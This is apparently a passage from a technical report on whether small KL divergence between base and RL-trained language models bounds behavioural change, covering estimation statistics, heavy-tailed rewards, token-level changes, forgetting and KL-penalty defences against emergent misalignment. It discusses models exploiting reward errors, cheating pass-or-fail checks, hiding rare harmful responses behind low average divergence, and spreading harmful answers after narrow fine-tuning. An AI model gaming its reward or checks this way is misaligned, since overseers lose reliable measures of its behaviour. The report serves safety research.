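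Comparing a base model with its RL-trained version is easier, because we can calculate the probability either model assigns to any response. But we still have to find the responses that matter. In the example where the probability of a harmful response rises to 1%, a sample of 32 responses has a 72% chance of containing no harmful ones. If it contains none, the average log ratio and the sampled Rényi estimate at any order are both about −0.01 nats. The full-vocabulary calculation would detect the change if a single token separated harmful responses from harmless ones, but it could miss most of the change if the two kinds of response diverged gradually.

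Bounded quantities are easier to estimate. Aiyer and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows with the square of the largest possible value and shrinks with the square of the error we can tolerate. JS divergence at a token position cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so by a standard bound, about 8,900 independent prompts are enough to estimate its mean at, say, the first token to within 0.01 nats with 95% confidence. We can't calculate such a number for mean KL unless we know how large the KL can get.

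The upper limit that keeps JS stable also hides how extreme a change is. If RL makes a response certain, the KL is 6.9 nats when the base model gave that response a probability of one in a thousand, and 13.8 nats when the probability was one in a million. The JS barely differs between the two cases, at 0.689 and 0.693 nats. Prompts that make up 1 in 10,000 of the distribution can add at most 0.00007 nats to the mean JS, however the model responds to them.

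| Statistic | What a low value limits | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | The share of prompts with a large distance | No fixed number, because one rare prompt can change it |
| Mean JS | The share of prompts with a large JS | About 8,900 prompts for an error of 0.01 nats |
| Median KL | The distance on half of the prompts | About 100 prompts to land between the 40th and 60th percentiles |
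| 99.9th percentile of KL | The distance on all but 1 prompt in 1,000 | About 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of drawing even one beyond it |
| Maximum KL | The distance on every prompt | Random sampling gives only a lower bound |
| Rényi divergence on one prompt | How far any response can rise on that prompt | Enough responses to include the rare ones, such as 300 for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% response |
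| Stakes-weighted mean KL | The average distance where mistakes cost most | About 100,000 ordinary prompts for each one from a 1-in-100,000 category, or far fewer if we sample the category directly |

The median is the easiest statistic to estimate but the least useful for safety, because it doesn't limit how large the distance can be on half of the prompts. High percentiles are worth reporting with the mean if the sample is large enough to estimate them. The sample maximum is also worth reporting, but it tends to grow with sample size, so comparing maxima between studies of different sizes is misleading. Finding the true maximum would take a deliberate search for the prompt with the largest distance.

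A stakes-weighted mean weights each prompt by how much harm a bad response could do. It equals D(Q) with the weights as Q. The weights are a matter of judgement, so it is best to fix them before seeing the results. The mean also doesn't show whether a change was for the better, because KL measures only its size. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests could have a very large stakes-weighted distance from its base.

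For high-stakes prompts, it therefore makes sense to estimate the probability of harmful responses directly under both models. Ordinary sampling needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities that small from 500 samples. Its method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often, samples from that version, and weights each response by how likely the original model was to write it. It can still miss harmful responses that the unsafe version rarely writes.

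The choice of token position can matter as much as the choice of statistic. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) compares two fine-tuned models with their common base on users' opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At one token position, the second model's mean KL was 1.8 times the first's (2.44 nats versus 1.35). At the first token the models generate, it was 149 times the first's (0.95 nats versus 0.0064). With the default chat template, the base model almost always uses its first token to open a block of reasoning, so a fine-tuned model that still does this will look nearly unchanged there.

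### Heavy-tailed rewards

The same arithmetic can make a KL penalty ineffective. Developers use the penalty partly to stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward, by keeping the model close to behaviour on which the reward is roughly right. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme rewards are not very rare among the base model's responses. Formally, for every positive k, e^(kt) times the probability of a reward above t must grow without limit as t increases.

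Under this assumption, some policy has an average reward as high as we like and a KL from the base model as close to zero as we like. The proof raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Since each of these responses earns more than t, together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL is roughly

(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / (base model's probability of a reward above t) ].

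Suppose the base model's probability of a reward above t falls as 1/t³, and the policy writes responses with rewards above t often enough to raise the average reward by at least 10. With t = 10,000, it writes them 0.1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it writes them 0.001% of the time, and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the probability falls as e^(−t) instead, the divergence stays near 10 nats however large t becomes.

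Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to models that write one token at a time. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward, the resulting policy may have a huge average reward yet be no more useful than the base model.

For light-tailed rewards, by contrast, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and any gain over the base model disappears as the KL goes to zero. Another theorem is more hopeful. If errors and true usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy become as useful as we like. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

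They also tested whether two open reward models were heavy-tailed. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. An adversarial search found a high-scoring token sequence, but it was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem also does not apply to bounded rewards, such as the pass-or-fail checks common in RLVR. A model that learns to cheat such a check can still produce rare harmful responses while its KL stays small, but it cannot earn unlimited reward.

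Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalising a Rényi divergence instead. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the average reward for a family of distributions that includes many heavy-tailed ones. The 1/t³ example is outside that family, but limiting the divergence of order 2 still limits its average reward because the reward has a finite variance.

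Zhang and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with scores from a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model only for evaluation. To make the training reward heavy-tailed, they raised the small model's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the evaluation score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the evaluation score typically rose and levelled off.

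They saw a similar pattern when a model learned to write token sequences that fooled a reward model, where the heavy tail arose without any change to the scores. This is encouraging, but the experiments used the same penalty coefficient for every Rényi order. Since Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for the same two models, part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites similar earlier evidence that a penalty combining KL with chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to order-2 Rényi divergence, reduced over-optimisation of the reward.

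### How often training would produce such changes

A defender of the small-update argument can reply, with good reason, that these results show what is possible but not how often training produces it. The worst cases need nearly all of the change to fall on a tiny share of prompts or responses, but an RL update alters parameters that the model uses for every prompt. RL also can't reward a response until the model samples it. If the base model gives a response to a prompt once in a million attempts, and that probability stays fixed, a run that samples 100,000 responses to the prompt has only about a 10% chance of producing it. Kwa and colleagues point out that their low-KL policies are just one family of high-reward policies, and they think reward and KL are more likely to both grow during training.

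But shared parameters do not force a model to change evenly. A model can learn a rule that applies only under some simple condition, like the policy in Cohen and colleagues' proof. A response that never appears in training can also become more likely if RL rewards something similar. Some developers adjust the penalty during training to keep the KL near a target. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues expect this to favour making rare exploits more extreme over making ordinary responses better.

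Such changes barely affect the mean, so settling this disagreement requires looking for rare changes in ordinary traffic and searching for the inputs where the two models differ most.

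## Measuring on training prompts and similar problems

RL acts directly on a model's responses to its training prompts, so these prompts are a natural place to look for a large change. Most published token-by-token comparisons use training prompts or similar problems, usually competition maths. In these comparisons, the RL-trained model's predictions match the base model's almost exactly at most tokens, and the few tokens where they differ account for most of the gain in accuracy.

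### How many tokens change

*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model, with two RLVR versions of it. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The team calculated the JS divergence between each version's predictions and the base model's at every token of that version's own responses to AIME problems.

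On AIME 2024, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and RL-trained models was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Even if the divergence reached its maximum of 0.69 nats at all the other positions, SimpleRL's mean would be about 0.014 nats. Yet the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 26% with SimpleRL and to 45% with DAPO.

To test the effect of the looser limit, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, changing only that limit. The run with the tighter limit on updates changed fewer positions, but its largest divergences were higher than the other run's.

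The changes also became more concentrated as training went on. The team used earlier checkpoints to score the final model's responses from one run. Divergence grew throughout training, but its 95th and 99th percentiles grew faster than the lower ones. A researcher who tracked only the median could have concluded that the model had stopped changing, even though its most-changed predictions were still shifting.

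The team also trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 42,000 worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). That model diverged from the base at many more positions than the RL-trained model did, and throughout the response. Part of this difference may come from the prefixes, because the supervised model writes in the style of its examples, which is unfamiliar to the base model. But by one measure of relative change, supervised fine-tuning also moved the parameters 2.4 times as far as RL in the 32B model and 7 times as far in the 7B model, with the same number of examples and training steps.

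### Changing only the prompts

The most useful comparison for this report would change only the prompts and keep the models and settings fixed. *Sparse but Critical* comes close by repeating its AIME 2024 measurement on AIME 2025 and, for the DAPO model only, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It describes the results as consistent with those on AIME 2024, but shows them as curves without stating percentages.

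The paper also measures divergence on the training data, which could show whether a model moves further from the base model on problems it was trained on. But this test uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with untruncated sampling and estimates of the full probabilities, while the main AIME results use truncated probabilities. If the two sets of curves differ, the prompts may not be the reason.

A cleaner comparison comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained the purely pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, then tested it on AIME problems from four years. As the measure of change, they used the share of positions at which the two models' most likely next tokens differ:

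| AIME year | Share of positions where the top tokens differ |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 4.7% |
| 2024 | 4.5% |
| 2025 | 4.7% |

The figure varies less between years than between correct responses (4.0%) and incorrect ones (4.7%). For this pair of models, the figure measured on one year's problems therefore predicts the figure for another year very well.

That is a very narrow test, however. Every AIME problem is a maths question with a whole-number answer. GPQA-Diamond covers different subjects, but its prompts are also single exam questions with one correct answer. None of these prompts involves a long conversation, a tool, a person in distress or a request for help with a crime. A small change in the figure between two AIME papers is therefore weak evidence that it would change little on prompts that do.

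### Swapping tokens between the models

*Sparse but Critical* tests whether the few changed tokens matter by mixing the two models within a single response, a method it calls cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model generates the response, but wherever the JS divergence between the two models' next-token predictions exceeds a threshold, the RL-trained model supplies the token instead. The base model then continues from the altered text. The reverse version swaps the two models' roles.

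The tests below used thresholds from 0.03 to 0.1 nats. The middle column counts only swaps that changed the token, because the two models often choose the same one.

| Test | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base text, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8% → over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL text, AIME 2024 | 29 (5%) | 26% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base text, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8% → over 44% |
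| Base tokens into DAPO text, AIME 2024 | 173 (10.1%) | 45% → under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL tokens into base text, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5% → over 14% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL text, AIME 2025 | 31 (4.7%) | 13% → under 4% |
| DAPO tokens into base text, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% |
| Base tokens into DAPO text, AIME 2025 | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

So swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to SimpleRL's level, or to lower SimpleRL's to the base model's. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps allowed, so no single token accounted for most of the difference. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

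Part of this result is guaranteed, because with a threshold of zero the RL-trained model would choose the token wherever the two models differed at all, and the mixture would write exactly as the RL-trained model does. The experiment's new finding is how few swaps are enough. A control supports this, because accuracy rose much more slowly when the team swapped tokens at random positions.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, report an even more striking recovery, but it deserves less weight because their procedure almost guaranteed it. They had each model always write its most likely token, and replaced the base model's token wherever the RL-trained model's differed. This reproduces the RL-trained model's own response one token at a time, and the accuracy matched that model's exactly on all four pairs they tested. Their other test, which is more informative,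 used the RL-trained model's choice only where the base model was uncertain. This still matched the full gain for one pair and came close for another.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling at random from the base model wherever the two models' top choices agree. Using the RL-trained model's token at the other 4% of positions raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL-trained model itself. This is about 90% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). The average response also grew to 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's length and close to the RL-trained model's 6,504. The base model still generated 96% of the tokens, but the text it was continuing now included tokens from the RL-trained model.

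A small mean distance can therefore come with a large change in outcomes, even on prompts much like those in training. Sorting responses into correct and incorrect, as in the previous section's two-group calculation, gives a minimum for that distance. A rise in accuracy from 8.2% to 44.8%, as with DAPO, requires a mean KL(RL‖base) of at least 0.48 nats per response, or 0.00016 nats per token over 3,000 tokens. The real distance was surely larger, but even a per-token mean that small would have been compatible with a fivefold rise in accuracy.

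### The opening of the response

Averages over a whole response also don't show where in the response the models differ. In *Sparse but Critical*, mean divergence was highest near the start, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied a lot, with isolated high values throughout.

Wang and colleagues found a sharper pattern in October 2026. They compared two purely pretrained models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, with versions trained directly on maths with RL. On the RL-trained models' responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, KL in both directions peaked at the first two tokens, then stayed small because both models were continuing the same opening.

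For Olmo, the favoured opening was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay". RL raised its probability from 14% to 65%, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.68 nats across those two tokens. Averaged over a 5,000-token response, that is only 0.00014 nats per token. Yet when the researchers forced the base model to start this way, its accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the RL-trained model's 75%. Forcing Qwen3-14B to start with "Alright" and a comma raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RL-trained version.

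The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, however, and Zhang and colleagues got a smaller effect on their harder problems. Forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of RL's gain, and later tokens from the RL-trained model added another 56%. Those later choices were hard to imitate. RL had made the model write "Wait" much more often, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. Most of the useful token replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

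They also checked whether position in the response predicts where the models diverge. This time they scored base-written responses and picked out the 10% of positions with the highest KL. When one of these positions was paired with one of the others, the base model's uncertainty identified the high-KL one about 95% of the time. Position in the response did so only about 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

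KL can still peak at the opening, because two tokens with by far the highest KL would be only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of positions in the top 10%. Measuring only the first few tokens would therefore miss most of the places where the models differ, and averaging over the whole response would mostly hide the peak.

Some of the change at the start of responses may also be a change in format. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the RL-trained model replaced the base model's first token in every response, and 43% of the replaced tokens were "Assistant". The base model was apparently still filling in the chat template, so part of the distance comes from learning to start answering. A strong preference for one first token also doesn't always help. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) finds that low-probability first tokens often lead to correct answers too, and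 that post-training can sharpen a model's preference among first tokens without a matching difference in how well they work.

### Re-ranking and what it implies

The best evidence for the small-update argument is which tokens RL promotes. *Sparse but Critical* examined positions with a JS divergence above 0.1. At these positions, the RL-trained model's top token was among the base model's top three over 90% of the time for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. RL had mostly reordered tokens that were already near the top of the base model's ranking.

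Akgül and colleagues found the same on responses to MATH-500 written by the base model. Across four pairs of models, the top choices differed at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and where they differed, the RL-trained model's choice was on average about second in the base model's ranking. They write that RL never promoted a token from outside the base model's top five, but by their own figures it did so at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, or roughly 1% to 3% of the disagreements.

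At about 5% of DAPO's high-divergence positions, the RL-trained model's top token had a probability below 1% under the base model. The swap experiment suggests that a DAPO response to an AIME problem contains around 400 high-divergence positions, so these promotions, though rare, could occur about 20 times in one response. *Sparse but Critical* acknowledges that they may matter for the improved reasoning.

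The algorithm also affects how much RL merely re-ranks. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon et al., May 2026) compared three methods on 30 training prompts that the base model solved at most twice in eight attempts. The first was GRPO. The second, RLSD, rewards the model for tokens that a copy of itself would favour after seeing a correct solution. When a response is correct, the third method, RLRT, instead gives extra credit to tokens that the informed copy considered less likely.

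At high-divergence positions, GRPO and RLSD kept about 80% of the base model's top candidates. RLRT kept only about half of the top 20, and it was over ten times as likely to rank first a token that the base model had given a probability below 0.1%. RLRT also performed better, scoring 27.9% on AIME 2024 when trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, against 19.8% for GRPO. Developers who want stronger models may therefore have a reason to choose methods that move the model further from the base.

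Kim and colleagues' comparison shows that "mostly re-ranking" describes the effect of certain training methods and need not hold for RL in general. They did not repeat the comparison on easy prompts, so it doesn't show whether RL moves a model further on hard prompts than on easy ones.

Even where RL only re-ranks tokens, the whole response may have been very unlikely under the base model. If a response contains 30 tokens that each had a probability of 20% under the base model, that model would choose all 30 about once in 10²¹ attempts. But this overstates the change, because many wordings can express the same solution. A better guide is how many problems the base model solves when given many attempts. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%. On these problems, RL made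 success more reliable without increasing the share the model could solve within 256 attempts.

There is good evidence that, in maths, RLVR often selects from abilities the base model already had. It is weaker evidence about dispositions, because a base model's plausible next tokens can include the start of both a refusal and a compliant answer. Swapping their order would count as re-ranking, but could turn a safe response into a harmful one. Wang and colleagues found, using two versions of "Okay", that a small change to the opening can sharply alter how often a base model responds harmfully to unsafe requests.

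Their work also suggests that some of a base model's habits don't come from human text. In the last part of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions generated by models) start with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2% without the edit. So when RL makes "Okay" more likely, it may be strengthening a habit that the base model picked up from other AI systems.

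All these RL runs trained models of at most 32 billion parameters, mainly on maths. Akgül and colleagues found that a small add-on to the base model, with under 0.5% as many parameters, could match the RL-trained models' accuracy after being trained on those models' responses to 100 problems. They tested this on two sets of maths problems, so the add-on might behave quite differently from the RL-trained model on other kinds of prompts, such as a request to delete a company's backups.

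## Testing whether the training-prompt figure predicts change elsewhere

KL on training prompts is easy to measure because RL software usually logs an estimate of it. If it reliably predicted how much a model had changed on other prompts, developers could skip much of the sampling on those prompts. The best evidence that it does comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on a new task predicts how much a model forgets about unrelated tasks.

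### The evidence for prediction

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and trained it separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some with RL and some by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The RL runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, which cover everyday reasoning, common misconceptions, general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

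At similar accuracy on the new task, the supervised models had forgotten much more than the RL-trained ones. Forgetting tracked KL(base‖RL), or KL(base‖supervised) for the supervised models, measured on the new task's prompts. Across the language models, a quadratic fit on KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

Language models are expensive to train many times, so the researchers did most of their analysis on a toy task. They taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even answer counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd answer for an odd digit, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. The researchers measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothes. On this task, the R² was 0.96, and the RL and supervised runs fell on the same curve.

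They also tested rival predictors on the toy task:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖RL) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(RL‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's parameters (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Squared-error (L2) distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations (best of two measures) | 0.55 |

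The two directions of KL did almost equally well, and both clearly beat the size of the parameter change.

The most persuasive result comes from an experiment that changed the KL deliberately. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Supervised training on the RL-trained network's answers caused as little forgetting as RL. On the toy task, then, forgetting depended on the answers the network learned to give, regardless of which algorithm trained it.

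The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to any of the tasks, before and after training. On a scale where identical representations score 1, the RL-trained model scored 0.94 and a supervised model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

### Why RL stays close on its own task

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem about why RL tends to end up with a low KL. It covers a simplified case with a finite set of possible responses, each either right or wrong. In this case, RL amounts to repeating two steps:

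1. Discard the wrong responses and rescale the probabilities of the right ones. Among all distributions that are always correct, this one has the lowest KL from the current model.
2. Move the model to the closest fit to that distribution that it can represent.

Repeating these steps leads to the policy with the lowest KL(RL‖base) among those that always answer correctly. Suppose the base model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. RL moves the probabilities of the right answers towards 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a KL of 0.92 nats. Supervised training on examples that always use the second answer would also reach perfect accuracy, but with a KL of 2.30 nats.

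The theorem assumes that the possible policies form an exponential family (a mathematically convenient set of distributions), that an always-correct policy exists among them, and that the fit in the second step is exact or nearly exact. The paper acknowledges that neural networks do not generally meet the first condition.

The theorem is also about minimising KL(RL‖base), whereas KL(base‖RL) best predicted forgetting. Suppose a base model answers correctly 20% of the time, and RL changes only the balance between right and wrong answers. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% moves KL(RL‖base) from 1.54 to 1.60 nats, but KL(base‖RL) from 3.19 to 5.03. At perfect accuracy, KL(base‖RL) is infinite. A guarantee about KL(RL‖base) therefore doesn't carry over to KL(base‖RL).

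More importantly, the theorem covers only the task being trained, so it helps explain why the figure is small on that task's prompts. The evidence linking the figure to change on other prompts comes from the experiments, and the paper acknowledges that it has no mechanism to explain this link.

### How much the language-model result supports

With an R² of 0.71, the curve's predictions would still have substantial errors, typically about 54% as large as those from guessing the average amount of forgetting every time. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors average to zero. But fitting a curve by ordinary least squares guarantees that the errors average to zero, so this is not evidence that the scatter is only noise.

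The choice of outcome also matters, because benchmark scores measure lost capability, and a model could keep all of its scores while becoming more willing to deceive a user. A measure of forgetting also misses harmful behaviours that the base model never showed. The small-update argument depends on a prediction about dispositions in models of the size that companies deploy, and a 3B model's scores on six benchmarks provide little evidence for one.

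### Attempts to find the same relationship

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general-knowledge questions or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from either a larger model or the starting model itself. For two small models (1 and 1.5 billion parameters), they reported KL(base‖RL) on the training task and the average loss on other tasks.

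Across these 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of only 0.27. The KL values range from 0.4 to about 1,255, so a straight line may be a poor fit. Using the logarithm of KL raises the correlation to about 0.62.

In all six combinations of model and task, the RL run had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* would predict. But between the two supervised runs in each combination, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six. Among the RL runs, KL ranged from 0.4 to 70.6, while the average change on other tasks stayed between a gain of 0.6 points and a loss of 1.6. KL therefore distinguished RL from supervised fine-tuning but ranked runs of the same kind poorly, which makes it a poor guide for a developer who wants to know which of two RL runs changed a model more elsewhere.

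The same KL can also come with very different changes in performance elsewhere, depending on the training task. RL on Countdown moved the Llama model by 70.6 with no average loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen model on its own general-knowledge answers moved it by only 3.0, and it lost 14 points. A safe KL threshold learned from one training task could therefore be badly wrong for another.

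*Retaining by Doing* attributes RL's low forgetting to training on responses that the current model writes. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Supervised fine-tuning also forgot much less when the researchers generated fresh responses before each pass through the data. These results agree with *RL's Razor* that on-policy data helps, but leave open whether KL is the best measure of the benefit. The other tasks included two safety datasets, so this study comes closer to testing dispositions, though an average over several tasks could hide a change on either dataset.

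*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives one theoretical reason why ordinary supervised training behaves differently. In its simple model, which mixes an old kind of output with a new one, supervised training on new data alone drives the old kind's share to zero because the objective does not reward keeping it.

In a separate test, even the direction of the relationship was inconsistent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on documents, using several supervised methods. After training on synthetic news, higher KL on the training data was associated with more forgetting of maths and instruction following, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.54. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, down to −0.55.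 However, each correlation used only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to reach the usual 5% significance level. The results are too noisy to support or refute the relationship.

The same paper found that skills that had improved most during earlier post-training tended to decline most during further fine-tuning, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.98 across four models. If safety behaviour follows this pattern, it could be more fragile than knowledge from pretraining.

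*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes in its theory that KL and forgetting are linked, but only among models with equal success on the new task. This approach is sensible given the conflicting evidence.

### Which prompts should the KL come from?

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the KL on the old task's prompts is what matters for forgetting. First, the average reward on an old task can fall by at most the range of possible rewards times the total variation distance between the old and new models' responses. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the per-response KL. Third, the chain rule breaks this KL(old‖new) into per-token values on prefixes the old model wrote.

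For example, if the per-response KL on an old task's prompts averages 0.02 nats, the average reward there can fall by at most 10% of its range. This limit loosens as responses get longer if the per-token KL stays the same. The argument does not use KL on the new task, which can substitute for the old-task KL only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough. The change-of-distribution bound gives no limit when the old prompts never occur in the new task.

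*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) supports the same choice of prompts. It shows that if a model has fully learned an old task under the standard cross-entropy loss, the later increase in its loss on that task equals KL(old‖new) on the task's data. In that case, KL on the old task measures forgetting directly, while KL on the new task is only a possible predictor of it.

To test how much models forget during RL, Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models, which take both images and text, on five tasks, one after another. The tasks were questions about medical images, navigation, visual maths, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the starting models did poorly, because a model may easily retain skills it already learned in pretraining.

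RL caused a lot of forgetting on this benchmark. It also lowered the 4B model's average score on a separate set of image-and-text benchmarks from 59.5% to 53.1%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that average more, to 44.9%.

The researchers also compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the current task's prompts. The "lost" column below subtracts final accuracy from accuracy just after training on each task:

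| Qwen3-VL model | KL penalty | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy after all five | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | No | 55.90% | 44.29% | 11.61 points |
| 2B | Yes | 48.82% | 42.32% | 6.50 points |
| 4B | No | 59.34% | 48.46% | 10.88 points |
| 4B | Yes | 58.67% | 52.15% | 6.52 points |
| 8B | No | 66.06% | 56.56% | 9.50 points |

The penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points in the 4B model and lowered it by 2.0 points in the 2B model. The 8B results include no run with the penalty. Luo and colleagues are therefore right that the penalty did not consistently improve final accuracy.

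But they also write that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting, which seems inconsistent with the last column. Both models lost about 40% less of what they had learned when training included the penalty. The 2B model did worse overall because it learned much less in the first place, which also left it with less to lose. The final accuracies also depend heavily on one task, navigation. The penalty raised the 4B model's final navigation accuracy from 15% to 33%, which accounts for nearly all of its average gain, and cut the 2B model's from 17% to 4%. More runs with different random seeds would show whether this difference is real.

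These results do not refute *RL's Razor* either. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their claim is about the KL at the end of a training run. A direct test would measure current-task and old-task KL across many runs and compare how well each predicts forgetting.

Results from Luo and colleagues' own method indirectly support using old-task KL. The method discourages further changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, and it needs no old prompts. In the 4B model, it reached a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best competing RL method, and its KL on earlier tasks was much lower. This fits their argument, but the two methods could differ in other ways that affect forgetting.

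### Penalties that aim to prevent harmful behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a closer test of whether training-prompt KL is informative about dispositions. In this phenomenon, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful response, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested whether a KL penalty could stop this spread. It used supervised fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and computed the penalty on the harmful training data.

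| Training data | Harmful answers to general questions, without → with penalty | Harmful answers in the training domain, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

Keeping KL low on the training data cut harmful answers outside the training domain by more than 90% in every case. This is good evidence that a limit on training-prompt KL can also limit how much a model's disposition changes on other prompts. Part of the effect may come from the model learning less overall, since harmful answers in the training domain also fell, by 31% to 62%. Each figure comes from a single run.

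The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra problems in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings. The model solved 30% to 38% of these problems without the penalty, depending on the difficulty, but 1% or fewer with it. The penalty did not lower accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with little training data, where the model scored 45% with it and 42% without.

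The penalty held back learning less in a small RL experiment on school maths with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. GRPO raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with it. That experiment tested only maths learning, so the evidence that the penalty prevents emergent misalignment comes from supervised fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that this protection is fragile, because a little further training without the penalty lets the misalignment spread.

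Another of their defences shows that two models can behave similarly on the training data but very differently elsewhere. They mixed in ordinary safe responses, equal to 5% of the training data, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. After training on bad medical advice, the model still gave harmful medical answers 52% of the time, about the same as without the safe responses. But it gave harmful answers to general questions 1.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% without them. These are rates of harmful answers, so the two models' KL on the medical data may have differed more.

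A developer can also apply the KL penalty to other prompts, such as those in a separate alignment dataset of honest and harmless answers. In supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, a penalty on about 300 such examples protected general behaviour better than adding the same examples to the training data. There was still a trade-off between learning the task and preserving alignment.

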